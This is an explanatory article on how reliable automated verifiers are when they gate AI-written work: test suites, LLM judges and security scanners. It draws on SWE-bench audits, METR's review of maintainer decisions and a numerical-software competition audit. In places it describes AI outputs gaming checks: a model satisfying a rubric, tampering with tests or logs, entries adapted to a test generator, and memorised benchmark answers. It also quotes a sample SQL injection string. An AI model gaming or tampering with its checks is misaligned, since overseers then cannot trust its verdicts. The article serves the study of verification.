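# The reliability of automated verifiers that check AI outputs against external standards

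## What an automated gate does and how its errors are counted

An automated verifier is a program or an AI model that returns a verdict on whether a piece of work meets a standard. Programmers have used one kind, the test suite, to check human-written code for decades. AI systems now write software, proofs, web pages, building designs and customer advice, often in larger volumes than people can read, and organisations have begun to use automated verdicts to decide which of these outputs go into use. The step where a verdict determines whether an output goes into use is called a *gate*.

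The *standard* behind a gate exists separately from the verifier. It may be a building code, an accessibility guideline, or a software project's requirements for new code. Few verifiers apply the standard directly. Usually, someone first turns parts of it into *encoded rules* that a program can run or a model can follow, and the verifier tests only those rules. A pass therefore means less than "this output is good", and how much less depends on where errors enter the gate and how often they occur.

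### One output on its way through a gate

Inspectors of manufactured goods worked out the basic procedure long ago. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), divides a conformity test into three operations: measuring a property, comparing the result with the requirement, and deciding what to do next.

Suppose a language model drafts the floor plan of an office, and the building code requires escape corridors to have a clear width of at least 1,200 mm. The verifier opens the plan file and reads the positions of the walls, which are its evidence. It then applies an encoded rule, "the distance between facing walls is at least 1,200 mm". It finds 1,250 mm and returns a pass, so the plan goes to the contractor. A bad corridor can pass this gate in four ways.

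**The standard does not forbid the defect.** If the code has no provision on glare, a perfect verifier would pass the plan even if the corridor ended in a low west-facing window that blinded people every afternoon. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on verifier errors in AI training, describes a similar case from Mahmoud and colleagues, if a grading rubric is treated as the standard. A model learned to satisfy the rubric under a strong grader, whose mistakes did not become more frequent during training. On 78.4% of prompts, judges working without the rubric still preferred the answers the model gave before this training. The fault lay in the criteria, so a better grader would not have helped.

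**The rule is missing or wrongly encoded.** For example, a building code requires a minimum clear width in a corridor, but the programmer encodes the distance between walls, which ignores a door that takes up half the corridor when it opens. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit by Xin of software that checks mathematical answers, which found that one configuration accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or larger. More often, the rules are incomplete. MBPP, a widely used collection of short programming tasks, supplies about three tests per task, so a program that handles those three inputs passes regardless of what it does with others.

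**The evidence is incomplete.** For example, a row of lockers may appear on the furniture drawing but not in the file the verifier reads. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) isolated this kind of failure by testing the formatter, the component that puts a tool's raw result into words for an AI agent and for the verifier that checks the agent. The experiment held a false answer fixed and changed only the formatter's wording. For false claims about scope, completeness and uncertainty, verifiers accepted the answer in 30 of 30 trials for each type under misleading wording and in none under clear wording. Clear wording does not always work, however, since it only reduced acceptance of false claims about where a result came from from 18 to 14 in 30. In a control on 46 selected false answers, changing the question put to the verifier had no effect by itself and supplying the facts helped partly, but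 doing both removed every wrong acceptance, so flaws in the evidence and in the verifier's rule can evidently mask each other.

**The decision is wrong.** The verifier has the right rule and all the evidence, reads a clear width of 1,150 mm that breaks the rule, and still passes the plan. Conventional programs seldom make this error, though a careless rounding step can cause it. Language models make it more often. Gupta and Joshi report that some judges approve a response consisting of a single colon. A crash or timeout also counts as this error if the gate treats it as a verdict. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) separates valid negative verdicts from failed verification attempts, because a failed attempt may reflect a broken server and carry no information about the output.

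That survey sets three conditions for a reliable programmatic verifier: the check runs correctly, its acceptance conditions represent the task adequately, and the model under test cannot tamper with it. Failures of the second condition include both gaps in the standard and badly encoded rules. These are worth distinguishing when the standard is external, because different people have to fix them. A programmer can correct the encoded corridor rule in an afternoon, but whoever writes the building code has to add a provision on glare. Tampering is mainly a way to cause the other failures deliberately, since a model can change the rules by editing the tests or change the evidence by editing the log.

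### Two errors and their conflicting names

A gate can make two kinds of error. In a *wrong acceptance* it passes a flawed output, and in a *wrong rejection* it refuses a sound one. OIML calls the probabilities of these errors the consumer's risk and the producer's risk, respectively, after the party each error usually harms.

Most papers call the errors "false positives" and "false negatives", but these terms have opposite meanings in different literatures. OIML lists "false positive" as another name for a false acceptance, and Gupta and Joshi follow the same convention, which is usual in work on AI training. Work on flaw detection reverses this convention. For example, *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on AI-assisted economic theory, uses "false positive" for a spurious objection to a sound argument and "false negative" for an error that the verifier failed to find. The meanings differ because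 "positive" refers to whatever the test is meant to detect, which is a good output in the first convention and a flaw in the second.

Conventions can differ even within a field. *When Verification Fails* (2026) studies language models as verifiers, as many of the training papers do, yet its tables label a wrong acceptance a false negative. They also count a "lucky catch", the rejection of a wrong solution for an invalid reason, as a "false positive". Lucky catches were common in the baseline run on 198 graduate-level science questions, where the verifier rejected 75 wrong solutions but identified the actual error in only 19 of them. Invalid reasons are tolerable when only the verdict is used, but not when the gate sends the stated reason back for repair. The terms *wrong acceptance* and *wrong rejection* avoid the confusion over labels.

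Two rates describe a verifier. The *miss rate* is the share of flawed outputs that it accepts, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound outputs that it rejects. Neither means much without the other, since a verifier that rejects everything has a miss rate of zero. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested verifiers that AI models had written for agent tasks. In one batch of 222 verifiers, between 68 and 75 rejected every test case they checked, depending on the condition. These accounted for 93.3–95.5% of all wrong rejections in the batch, so hardly any individual verifier had a false-alarm rate near the average.

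A single overall error rate also does not show whether a verifier mostly accepts wrong answers or rejects right ones. *Verification Mirage* (2026) examined models that checked their own answers to questions about medical images. The adjusted odds of a verification error were 56.2 times higher when the answer was wrong than when it was right, so the errors were overwhelmingly acceptances of wrong answers.

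On the same outputs, one verifier can err mostly by rejecting correct answers and another mostly by accepting wrong ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) compared a rule-based checker with a language model on 500 answers to mathematics problems. The rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 answers and wrongly accepted none. For example, it rejected 0.028672 because the answer key had the equal fraction 448/15625. The language model wrongly rejected 81 answers and wrongly accepted 168, including one that ended in an empty answer box for a sum whose answer is −50.

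When a verifier compares a measured value with a limit, its operator can make one kind of error less likely by making the other more likely. The corridor gate could require 1,250 mm instead of 1,200 mm to allow for imprecise drawings. OIML calls such a margin a guard band. The extra 50 mm lowers the risk of accepting a corridor that is too narrow but raises the risk of rejecting an adequate one, and only a better measurement reduces both risks.

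### From error rates to the flaws that remain

Someone who uses accepted outputs wants to know how many of them are flawed. That share, the *residual flaw rate*, depends on the verifier and also on how often the model produces flawed work. Write *p* for the share of outputs that are flawed before the gate, *m* for the miss rate and *a* for the false-alarm rate. Flawed outputs that pass make up *pm* of the total. Sound outputs that pass make up (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*). The residual flaw rate is the flawed part of everything that passes:

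*r* = *pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*))

If a verifier with *m* = 30% and *a* = 5% checks 1,000 outputs, 20% of which are flawed, it accepts 60 of the 200 flawed outputs and 760 of the 800 sound ones. Of the 820 accepted outputs, 60 are flawed, or 7.3%. The table shows the same calculation for a weaker and a stronger model checked by the same verifier.

| Flawed before the gate (*p*) | Accepted: flawed / sound | Residual flaw rate (*r*) | Rejected: flawed / sound | Share of rejections that are wrong |
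|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 150 / 475 | 24.0% | 350 / 25 | 6.7% |
| 20% | 60 / 760 | 7.3% | 140 / 40 | 22% |
| 2% | 6 / 931 | 0.6% | 14 / 49 | 78% |

The verifier is identical in all three rows. With the best model, only 0.6% of accepted outputs are flawed, mostly because 98% of the model's outputs were sound before the verifier checked them. But 49 of the 63 rejections, about four in five, are wrong. People who investigate the rejections and find most of them wrong may well start to override the verifier, including in the 14 cases where it is right.

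The formula can also be written in terms of odds, which separates the model's contribution from the verifier's. The odds that an accepted output is flawed equal the odds before the gate multiplied by *m*/(1 − *a*). For this verifier the factor is 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32, so a pass cuts the odds of a flaw by roughly two thirds, whichever model produced the output. If *m* equals 1 − *a*, the factor is 1, and the verdict carries no information because the verifier accepts flawed and sound outputs equally often. These calculations assume one attempt per task. A model that retries until an output passes gives the verifier more chances to err.

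Published error rates need careful reading because the same errors can be divided by different totals. In the 20% row, the 60 flawed outputs that the gate accepts are 30% of the flawed outputs (the miss rate), 6% of all outputs, and 7.3% of the accepted outputs (the residual flaw rate). Papers use "false positive rate" for more than one of these. OIML's formula for the global consumer's risk gives the 6% figure, and its "specific consumer's risk", the probability that a particular accepted item fails the requirement, corresponds to the 7.3%. The language model in the 500-answer comparison has a published rate of 33.6%, which is 168 divided by all 500 answers. Its miss rate must be higher, because some of the 500 answers were correct and do not count in its denominator.

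### What a measured miss rate depends on

To count wrong acceptances, an evaluator needs a way to tell which outputs are flawed. OIML requires a separate measurement with much smaller uncertainty than the one under test, such as a reading from a better ohmmeter when the item is a resistor. For software or advice, the evaluator relies on a *reference judgement*, such as an expert's review or a larger set of tests, which has errors of its own.

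The number of wrong acceptances can depend heavily on the standard used to count them, as Zhang (2026) shows in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. The study trained small language models on MBPP tasks, rewarding programs that passed the original tests, and then ran an extended suite with about 105 tests per task. In the main experiment, 2,821 rewarded programs failed the extended suite, so an evaluator who trusted that suite would record 2,821 wrong acceptances. Zhang audited all of them under written rules that a human adjudicator signed. Under the first version of the rules, 68.84% of the programs were wrong. Refinements to the rules lowered the share to 59.91% and then to 47.57%, with an uncertainty interval from 36.4% to 60.5%. The count of wrong acceptances therefore fell by more than half, although the programs and the original tests had not changed. Most of the other programs failed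 because of faulty tests in the extended suite, which rejected correct code, used inputs that the task had ruled out, or required one convention where the task allowed several. Others failed because of time limits.

Official answer keys can also be wrong. NIST, the US standards institute, examined the program analysers Astrée and Frama-C on Juliet, a suite of test programs that comes with a list of their known errors. It found thousands of mistakes in the list. An evaluator who scored the analysers against the list without checking it would have blamed them for its mistakes.

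The miss rate also depends on which flawed outputs the verifier faces. In physical measurement, OIML explains, wrong decisions cluster near the limit, where the chance of error can reach 50%, so an inspector makes few of them when borderline items are rare. Verifiers of AI outputs show a similar pattern. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models solve problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and then had each model judge solutions from all 15 without an answer key. Verifiers caught the errors of weak models more often than those of strong ones. The difficulty of the problem mattered mainly for correct solutions, which verifiers recognised more reliably on easy problems. Gupta and Joshi give figures for both effects from this study. A verifier's miss rate rose from 32% to 83% as the model that wrote the solutions became stronger.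 The share of correct solutions wrongly rejected was 49.0% in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest. The models in the study, GPT-4o and open models of up to 72 billion parameters, are no longer current, so the exact figures should not be applied to newer ones.

The effect can make a forecast much too optimistic. Suppose a weak model produces 50% flawed outputs and a strong one 20%, with a false-alarm rate of 5% for both. With the miss rate of 32% measured on the weak model, the formula predicts that switching to the strong model will reduce the residual flaw rate from 25% to 8%. If the miss rate rises to 83%, the residual flaw rate falls only to 18%. Accepted work still improves, but the gate lowers the strong model's flaw rate only from 20% to 18%.

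Averages over tasks mislead in the same way. Before training, Zhang sampled solutions and flagged the tasks whose original tests accepted faulty ones. On the flagged tasks, 45.9% of the programs that later passed the original tests failed the extended tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks.

### Soundness and coverage

Some verifiers come with a guarantee instead of a measured error rate. A *sound* verifier never accepts an output that breaks its encoded rules. The term comes from program analysis, where NIST's *SATE V Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria* defines it slightly more broadly. A sound tool may decline to give a finding, but every finding it gives is correct, whether it reports that a location in the code has a weakness or that it doesn't. To meet the criteria, a tool had to make no incorrect findings and produce findings for at least 60% of either the faulty or the faultless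 locations in one test case, for one class of weakness. NIST notes that such a tool is still valuable even if it ignores dozens of other classes.

Whether a verifier is sound depends on its assumptions. In NIST's example, one tool assumes that file permissions are set as the test requires, and another assumes the worst case. They reach different findings about the same code, and both are correct. Finding no errors does not make a verifier sound. *Theorist Toolbox* notes that when a language model attacks proposed economic results, a surviving result has withstood only the attacks tried, and the attacking model will miss a mistaken lemma that it and the proposing model both accept.

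*Coverage*, the share of the standard's requirements that the encoded rules test, is a separate property. A sound corridor checker never passes a plan with facing walls 1,100 mm apart, but it always passes the blocked doorway, which its rules don't test. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) publishes both the web accessibility guidelines, WCAG, and a format for writing rules to test them, *Accessibility Conformance Testing (ACT) Rules Format 1.1* (2026). A draft of the *ACT Rules Format* warns that most rules test only part of a requirement, so a page can pass the rule and fail the requirement. According to W3C's *About ACT Rules*, a page that fails a rule may also still conform to the guidelines, because they accept a conforming alternate version in place of the failing page.

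A verifier's coverage alone does not determine its miss rate, even if the verifier is sound. For example, a verifier that soundly encodes 40 of a code's 100 requirements has 40% coverage. If 90% of flawed designs break at least one of those 40, it misses at most 10% of flawed designs. But if the model generating the designs has learned to satisfy the 40 and errs mostly on the other 60, so that only 10% of flawed designs break an encoded requirement, the same verifier can miss up to 90%.

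## Unit tests and AI-written software patches

A unit test runs a piece of a program on a fixed input and compares the result with the expected one. A suite of these tests can determine whether a *patch*, a change to a program proposed by a developer or an AI agent, is accepted. Some of the tests fail on the old code and must pass on the new code, as evidence that the patch fixes the reported problem. The rest pass on the old code and must keep passing, as evidence that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

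SWE-bench, a benchmark for AI coding agents, uses tests to check the agents' patches. Each task pairs a resolved issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects with the *pull request*, the submission in which a developer fixed it, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). An agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests, and its patch passes only if every test passes. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

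A patch can pass both kinds of test and still break more cases than it fixes. Suppose a calendar library treats a year as a leap year if it is divisible by 4 and not by 100. A user reports that it gets 2000 wrong, because years divisible by 400 are also leap years. An agent deletes the condition about 100, so the function now tests only divisibility by 4. The test for 2000 used to fail and now passes, and the suite's only other tests, for 2023 and 2024, still pass. The gate accepts the patch, but the function now wrongly treats 1900 as a leap year, and the patch breaks three century years for every one it fixes.

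### Test verdicts and maintainers' decisions

Maintainers, who decide what enters a project's code, normally read a patch as well as testing it. In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, published a comparison of maintainers' decisions with the results of SWE-bench Verified's tests. Four maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the tests. The patches came from five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers worked on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

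Maintainers do not always agree on which patches are good, so METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The reviewers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided all merge rates by 0.68, so a model whose patches were accepted on 34% of tasks would score 50%. METR counted any patch that failed the tests as rejected.

On this adjusted scale, the merge rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for noise in their decisions.

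If every refusal by a maintainer marks a flaw, the counts also give a rough miss rate. Five models each attempted 95 tasks, for 475 attempts in total, and the 265 that passed the tests are about 56% of them. After the adjustment, maintainers would refuse passing patches equal to about 24% of all attempts, so the residual flaw rate is about 43%. Including the attempts that failed the tests, maintainers would refuse about 68% of all attempts, so the tests miss about 35% of the patches that maintainers would refuse.

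The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject mergeable AI patches by chance as often as they rejected the human ones. With only 47 human patches, the 68% could be off by about 13 points either way, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The setting was also artificial, because the issues were old and the maintainers lacked their usual automated checks, although METR made the review more lenient by asking them to ignore missing tests. Still, the gap appeared in all three projects, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. It also remained when METR used a looser standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, while the models' scores were again roughly half their test scores.

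Better tests could address only some of the maintainers' reasons for refusing patches. Some patches did not resolve the issue, contained bugs, or broke unrelated code, and a test with the right input could have exposed these functional failures. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the refusals to basic functional errors. Other patches worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Projects leave many such norms unwritten, and a unit test could not encode them anyway, because it checks what code does when it runs, not how the code reads.

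Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches that passed the tests varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced many more acceptable patches than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional failures among its passing patches. Claude Opus 4 produced few additional acceptable patches, although on many tasks where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, it failed only on code quality. Its test score therefore rose faster than its number of acceptable patches.

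Other studies confirm, without relying on maintainers' opinions, that patches with functional failures can pass the tests used to check them. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies of how researchers decide whether a patch is correct. In one of these, PatchDiff, 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's selected tests were run against all the tests available to the projects' developers, and 68 (about 8%) failed. The share can be lower where the task is self-contained and the tests are demanding. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) examined patches for programming-contest problems, whose tests are designed to rule out plausible wrong answers. Of 216 patches that passed but differed from the known solution, only 4 were wrong.

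METR does not treat the gap it found as a limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt and could not revise its patch after feedback, whereas human developers usually can. METR also expects that better prompting would resolve many of the code-quality problems. It found only weak evidence that merge rates are improving more slowly than test scores. Stronger models have appeared since Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released in September 2025, so the size of the gap may have changed.

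### Correct patches that fail

METR assumed in its scoring that any patch that fails the tests deserves to fail. To check this, its maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches on 27 tasks and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one task. However, the 31 patches were not a random sample, and OpenAI found far more wrong rejections when it examined tasks that models struggle with.

For an audit published in February 2026, OpenAI ran its o3 model on SWE-bench Verified 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. OpenAI's summary describes these faults as tests that reject correct solutions, though its detailed account also includes faults in the problem descriptions. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests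 required details of one particular implementation. In 18.8%, they checked for functions that the description never mentioned, and 5.1% had other problems.

The share of flawed tasks in the whole benchmark is lower than 59.4%, because OpenAI selected tasks that a model often failed, and a faulty test is one reason for failing. The 59.4% corresponds to 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. That would be the overall rate if the other 362 tasks were all sound. Even this is higher than the 5–10% estimated earlier by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

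Two of OpenAI's examples show how a correct patch can fail the tests. In one, the task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the original developer chose and that doesn't appear in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem but gives the function another name fails with an import error. In the other, the original pull request fixed three bugs in a mathematics library, and the tests check all three even though the task description covers only one.

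*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) looked for the same fault in patches from leading entries to SWE-bench Verified. On tasks that judges had flagged for over-specific tests, 90% of 2,434 failing patches passed all the regression tests and failed only the tests of the fix. On tasks that neither judge had flagged, 51% of 812 failing patches did so. Over-specific tests would produce this difference, but fixes that are hard to get right could produce the same pattern.

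These tests also favour a model that has seen the answer, so a pass can be evidence of memory as much as of skill. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's auditors considered almost impossible. One required a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the issue did not clearly call for. The model's reasoning showed that it had memorised the parameter from the software's release notes.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of longer tasks, and later audited that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the 731 public tasks. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspect. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of the 286 broken. Engineers also reviewed the flagged tasks, with five assigned to each, and judged 249 broken. These counts are 27.4% and 34.1%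 of all 731 tasks, so OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken. Nobody reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks in the same depth, so the counts leave out any broken tasks that the filter missed.

The 30% of tasks counted as broken includes some whose tests are so weak that an incomplete fix can pass, so it does not measure how often tests reject correct fixes. Weak tests were the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review. Models can also pass some broken tasks. The best pass rate on the 731 tasks had reached 80.3%, so if 30% of them are broken, the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation.

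OpenAI attributes many of these faults to where the tests came from. A developer who writes tests for a pull request wants to confirm one specific change, often after a long discussion with the maintainers, and has no reason to allow for other solutions. SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro use those tests to judge solutions that the developer never saw.

### The same rules on new inputs

In November 2026, *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) audited the five leading entries in a public competition for fast QR factorisation on graphics processors. QR factorisation splits a matrix *A* into an orthogonal matrix *Q*, whose columns are perpendicular and of length one, and a matrix *R* with only zeros below its diagonal. The audit kept the original checker and changed only the inputs, so unwritten norms and reviewers' tastes cannot explain its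 results.

Computers carry out QR factorisation with small rounding errors, so the competition set tolerances for how far the product of the factors could differ from *A* and how far *Q* could be from orthogonal. The organisers checked each entry on 22 test cases, timed and checked it on 12 more, and ranked the entries that passed every check by speed. The winning entry ran 107 times faster than the baseline, which uses a routine by the chip maker NVIDIA. The results are better evidence about fixed tests than about AI authorship, because only some entrants reported using AI agents. One of them, who was new to QR and finished fifth, described running nearly 2,000 experiments with agents in fifteen days.

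The auditors produced 1,050 further cases with the organisers' own input generator and applied the organisers' own checker.

| Program | Timed competition cases failed (of 12) | Further cases failed (of 1,050) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st place | 0 | 155 |
| 2nd place | 0 | 46 |
| 3rd place | 0 | 327 |
| 4th place | 0 | 3 |
| 5th place | 0 | 357 |
| Baseline | 0 | 0 |
| Baseline with coarsely rounded input | 8 | 619 |

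The winning program returned infinite or undefined values on some inputs. The fifth-placed program failed 34% of the further cases. A program with that failure rate would pass 12 randomly drawn cases less than 1% of the time, so its clean record in the competition is unlikely to be luck. The official cases may have been easier than the generator's full range, or the program may have been adapted to them. Four of the five entries contain code that recognises the generator's constructions, which is direct evidence of adaptation. One of these entries processes only 768 columns when it detects a particular kind of matrix with 1,024 columns.

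### Verdicts that change between runs

A *flaky* test can pass on one run and fail on another run of the same code. OpenAI found tests in the original SWE-bench that could fail because of the operating system or the Python version. Fountoulakis and colleagues found a similar problem in a sister competition for Cholesky factorisation, another way of splitting a matrix. One entry failed on 85 inputs, but it passed every time when the auditors reran five of these cases three times each, and they could not explain the difference. They did not rerun the QR failures in a fresh environment, so a few of those may be flaky too, though the baseline had no failures, which suggests that the test environment was stable.

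Programmers often deal with flaky tests by rerunning a failed test and accepting the patch if it then passes. This reduces wrong rejections but also lets through more patches with intermittent faults. A patch with a fault that shows up in one run out of five passes a single run 80% of the time. If three tries are allowed, it is accepted 99.2% of the time, because it is rejected only if all three runs fail.

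The program that reads the test logs can also be wrong. *UTBoost* (2025), an audit of SWE-bench, reports that repairing this program alone changed the verdicts on 79 patches in the Verified set.

### What stronger test suites can repair

More tests catch more faults, but the gain depends heavily on the choice of inputs. If a program fails on a share *ε* of inputs, the chance that it passes *k* randomly chosen tests is (1 − *ε*)^*k*. The faulty leap-year function is wrong in 3 years out of every 400, so 100 random years would miss the fault 47% of the time, while a programmer who thinks of century years needs only one test. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, calculate that a fault affecting one input in 10,000 goes undetected in 1,000 random tests about 90% of the time. They also cite an overflow error that remained in Java's standard binary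 search for nearly a decade because nobody tested it on a large enough array. They prefer formal proof, which covers every input but needs a precise specification.

*UTBoost* identified 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with too few tests and added more tests to them. The new tests showed that 92 of the 584 patches that had passed on those tasks (about 16%) were wrong. That rate applies to tasks with known weak tests, not to the benchmark as a whole.

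Adding tests to a suite cannot make it accept a correct patch that it already rejects. Wu and colleagues point out that, for a fixed set of patches, extra tests can only shrink the accepted set or leave it unchanged, and some of the patches they remove may be correct. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for all 500 Verified tasks, but had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of them because they were tied to the behaviour of the original fix. The revised suite then rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a way to guard against over-strict tests: keep a new test only if the original fix and every patch not already labelled incorrect still pass it. These labels can also be mistaken. When two people independently checked 15 patches labelled incorrect, one agreed with the label on 10 and the other on 12.

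Sometimes nobody can say what the right test would be. PatchDiff also compared how the 877 patches and the original fixes behaved on newly generated inputs, and found suspicious differences in 260. Reviewers examined 77 of these and judged 22 incorrect, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. When an issue doesn't specify how the software should behave, its maintainers must decide that before anyone can write a fair test.

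*Mutation testing* helps find the missing inputs. A tool makes small changes to correct code, one at a time, and runs the suite on each altered version, or *mutant*. A mutant that passes every test reveals a fault that the suite would miss. For example, a correct leap-year function might have tests for 2000, 2023 and 2024. If the tool removes the exception for years divisible by 400, the test for 2000 fails. If it also removes the rule that years divisible by 100 are not leap years, all three tests pass, so the programmer needs to add a test for 1900. A mutant that replaces 400 with 500 passes all four tests, and the programmer needs to test another year, such as 2400, to catch it.

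*SWE-ABS* applies mutation testing, which checks whether tests catch deliberately planted faults, to whole patches. It generates plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then writes tests that reject them. The method's value depends on which faults are planted. It offers little protection against a requirement missing from both the code and the tests, and it does not show whether a test's expected result is correct. Some mutants, the versions with planted changes, behave exactly like the original, so no test can reject them and a person may waste time trying to write one.

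Stated error tolerances solve a narrower problem, which is that a test demanding exact equality would reject sound numerical code over harmless rounding. A tolerance sets the acceptable error in advance, but it still has to suit the use. The audit of the QR competition included a deliberately degraded control, which rounded each input from 24 significant bits to 8 before calling the baseline routine. The checker rejected all 300 of the control's results on two of the smaller matrix sizes, but only 49 of 450 on the three sizes from 1,024 upwards, because the tolerances grow in proportion to matrix size. As with a guard band, tighter limits for large matrices could also reject sound routines, since ordinary rounding errors accumulate as matrices grow.

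## Security scanners and AI-written code

A program can pass its whole test suite and still expose its database to anyone who types the right characters into a search box, because an attacker will choose inputs that no programmer thought to test. Many organisations therefore also use a security scanner, which examines source code without running it. This method, called *static analysis*, needs neither test inputs nor a working server, so a scanner can check every change to a project automatically.

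### How a scanner finds a flaw

Suppose an AI model writes a web page that lists a customer's orders. The page takes a name from the web address and builds a database query by joining strings: `"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"`. A visitor who enters `' OR '1'='1` as the name changes the query so that it returns every customer's orders. Programmers call this attack SQL injection, after SQL, the language used for database queries.

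A scanner first parses the code into a tree of elements such as assignments and function calls, so that spacing and layout no longer matter. It then applies its rules to the tree. The simplest rules match a pattern, such as any database call whose query joins several strings. Bandit, a scanner for Python, and Semgrep, which handles many languages, mostly work this way. Pattern rules are fast, but the database rule would also flag a harmless query that joins two fixed strings.

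CodeQL, a scanner from GitHub, can also trace data through a program. Its rules list *sources*, where an outsider's data enters, and *sinks*, where such data can do damage. In the example, the web address is a source and the database call is a sink. The scanner raises an alert if data can travel from a source to a sink without passing through anything that makes it safe. If the programmer sends the name to the database as a separate parameter, the database treats it only as data, and the alert disappears.

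Finally, the scanner labels the alert with an entry from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public list of weakness types maintained by the MITRE Corporation. SQL injection, for example, is CWE-89. The alert also gives a file, a line number and a short message. A sample alert in *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (Gnieciak and Szandala, 2025) reads "User input is used directly in a SQL query."

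Suppose another page displays an invoice whose number appears in the web address. The query is safe, but the code doesn't check that the invoice belongs to the logged-in user, so anyone can read every invoice by trying successive numbers. There is no dangerous pattern in the tree or dangerous path for the data. Whether a page needs this authorization check depends on its purpose, since the same code would be correct for a public catalogue. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) point out in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* that pattern rules cannot detect such omissions.

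Spotting a missing access check usually requires knowledge of the project itself. Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A.S.E 2.0*, built 145 coding tasks from publicly recorded vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects. In almost all the access-control tasks, a secure solution depended on a rule specific to that project. OpenEMR, a medical-records system, has its own function, `aclCheckCore`, for checking whether a user may handle amendments to patients' records. A scanner can't detect that a new page needs this call unless someone writes a rule for it, which CodeQL allows.

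Security scanners can also miss flaws that an AI model creates by deleting a check. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) examined 96 sequences in which GPT-4o repeatedly revised code, and found that scanners missed deleted defensive logic and weakened error handling because the remaining code matched none of their rules.

### How many weaknesses the rules cover

*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the CWE has 943 entries and that Amazon's scanner CodeGuru documents 131 detectors for Python, some of which match no CWE entry. These numbers indicate coverage only roughly, because one detector may cover several entries and some entries concern hardware.

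Scanners also differ greatly in what they report. In *LLM-CSEC*, Shahid, Ahmed and Ranjan (2025) ran three scanners on the same C and C++ programs, written by ten AI models. CodeQL reported 37 types of weakness, Snyk Code 10 and CodeShield 3. Nobody checked which alerts were correct, so the counts do not rank the tools by accuracy, but they show how much a clean result depends on the choice of scanner. When the prompt stressed security, the number of types fell from 37 to 29 with CodeQL but rose from 10 to 12 with Snyk Code.

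CodeQL could analyse only the C and C++ files that compiled. A file that does not compile produces no alerts, so a gate that just counts alerts would pass it.

A scanner can miss a weakness even when it has a query for it. Morkonda, Selim and Assal (2026), in *Security of LLM-generated Code*, collected 567 Python snippets from seven AI tools, using prompts designed to invite 12 types of weakness. CodeQL found no instances of six types. It had no query for three of these, but it does have one for SQL injection, another of the six. GPT-4o reported 51 SQL injections in the same snippets. GPT-4o can also be wrong, but Morkonda and colleagues describe one snippet that put outside input directly into a SQL query without checking it. One possible reason for the misses is that the snippets are fragments. If data enters a fragment in a way that is not on the scanner's list of sources, the scanner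 has no path to trace.

### What a pass is worth

Measuring how many flaws scanners miss requires examining the code by other means. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) used manual review in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*. GPT-4o wrote the 1,080 Python samples, criticising and revising its own code before giving each final version. It attempted 108 tasks ten times each, and each task was designed to invite one particular weakness. One reviewer checked every sample for the weakness its task targeted. A second checked one sample per task, and the two agreed very closely (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.94). The study found that 39% of the samples were vulnerable.

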